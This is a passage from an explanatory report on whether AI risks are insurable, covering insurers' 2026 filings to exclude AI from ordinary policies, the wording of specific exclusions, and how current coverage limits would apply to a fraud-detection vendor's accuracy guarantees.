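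The Geneva Association also considers traditional AI, which performs narrow tasks such as classification, relatively insurable. It argues that such systems have more predictable risks because they operate within defined limits and rely on existing data. This argument is reasonable for the fraud model's ordinary errors but weaker for distribution shift, because relying on existing data makes a model vulnerable when the data change.

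The association calls its scoring subjective and intends it as a basis for discussion, so the number of red marks matters less than the reasons for them. The nine criteria include no separate test for independence, although a risk could score well on most of them and still be impossible to pool. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* adds that test to its shorter list.

### Exclusions from ordinary policies

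Meanwhile, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies, according to CSIS. It also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests for such exclusions by April 23, 2026.

These filings concern liability for AI, especially generative AI, much more broadly than accuracy guarantees. ISO, a company that writes standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against common claims by other people. The exclusion took effect in January 2026 and lets insurers refuse to cover injuries, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI, as Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* explains. It would hardly affect the example contract, because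 the fraud model isn't generative and a missed theft causes the shop a different kind of loss, a financial one.

Liability insurers also worry about different cases. Hinton reports that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits RAND examined were about intellectual property or the improper training of models. Of 713 public incidents with generative AI, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Such figures are of little use for estimating how often a fraud detector will miss its target.

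Some exclusions are broader. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed one that removes cover for any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. If a fraud-detection vendor's professional liability policy contained that wording, the policy probably wouldn't cover a broken accuracy promise, even though the vendor's model isn't generative.

Approval of an exclusion also doesn't show that an insurer uses it. AIG has permission for one but has said it has no current plans to apply it, according to CSIS. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted this particular exclusion. RAND concluded that the largest group of insurers neither cover nor exclude AI explicitly. Their customers may be covered but may have to go to court to establish it. The insurance broker Willis found a sharper change in professional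 liability, where insurers moved between January 2025 and January 2026 from not mentioning AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions.

CSIS also cites a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy as evidence that insurers are retreating. In the table, 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded, though its label for them also allows for cover that a customer arranges specially. Many of those combinations would be odd anyway, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. The Geneva Association adapted the table from work Aon published in 2023, before the recent filings, so it can't show how insurers have changed their policies since.

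*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful about explicit AI cover and argues that limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. CSIS puts the highest current limits for specialist AI products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. At those limits, a fraud vendor with 100 contracts could insure the full $12 million it would lose if all of them had a three-month shift in the same year. With 1,000 contracts, it would lose $120 million and have to bear most of that itself.
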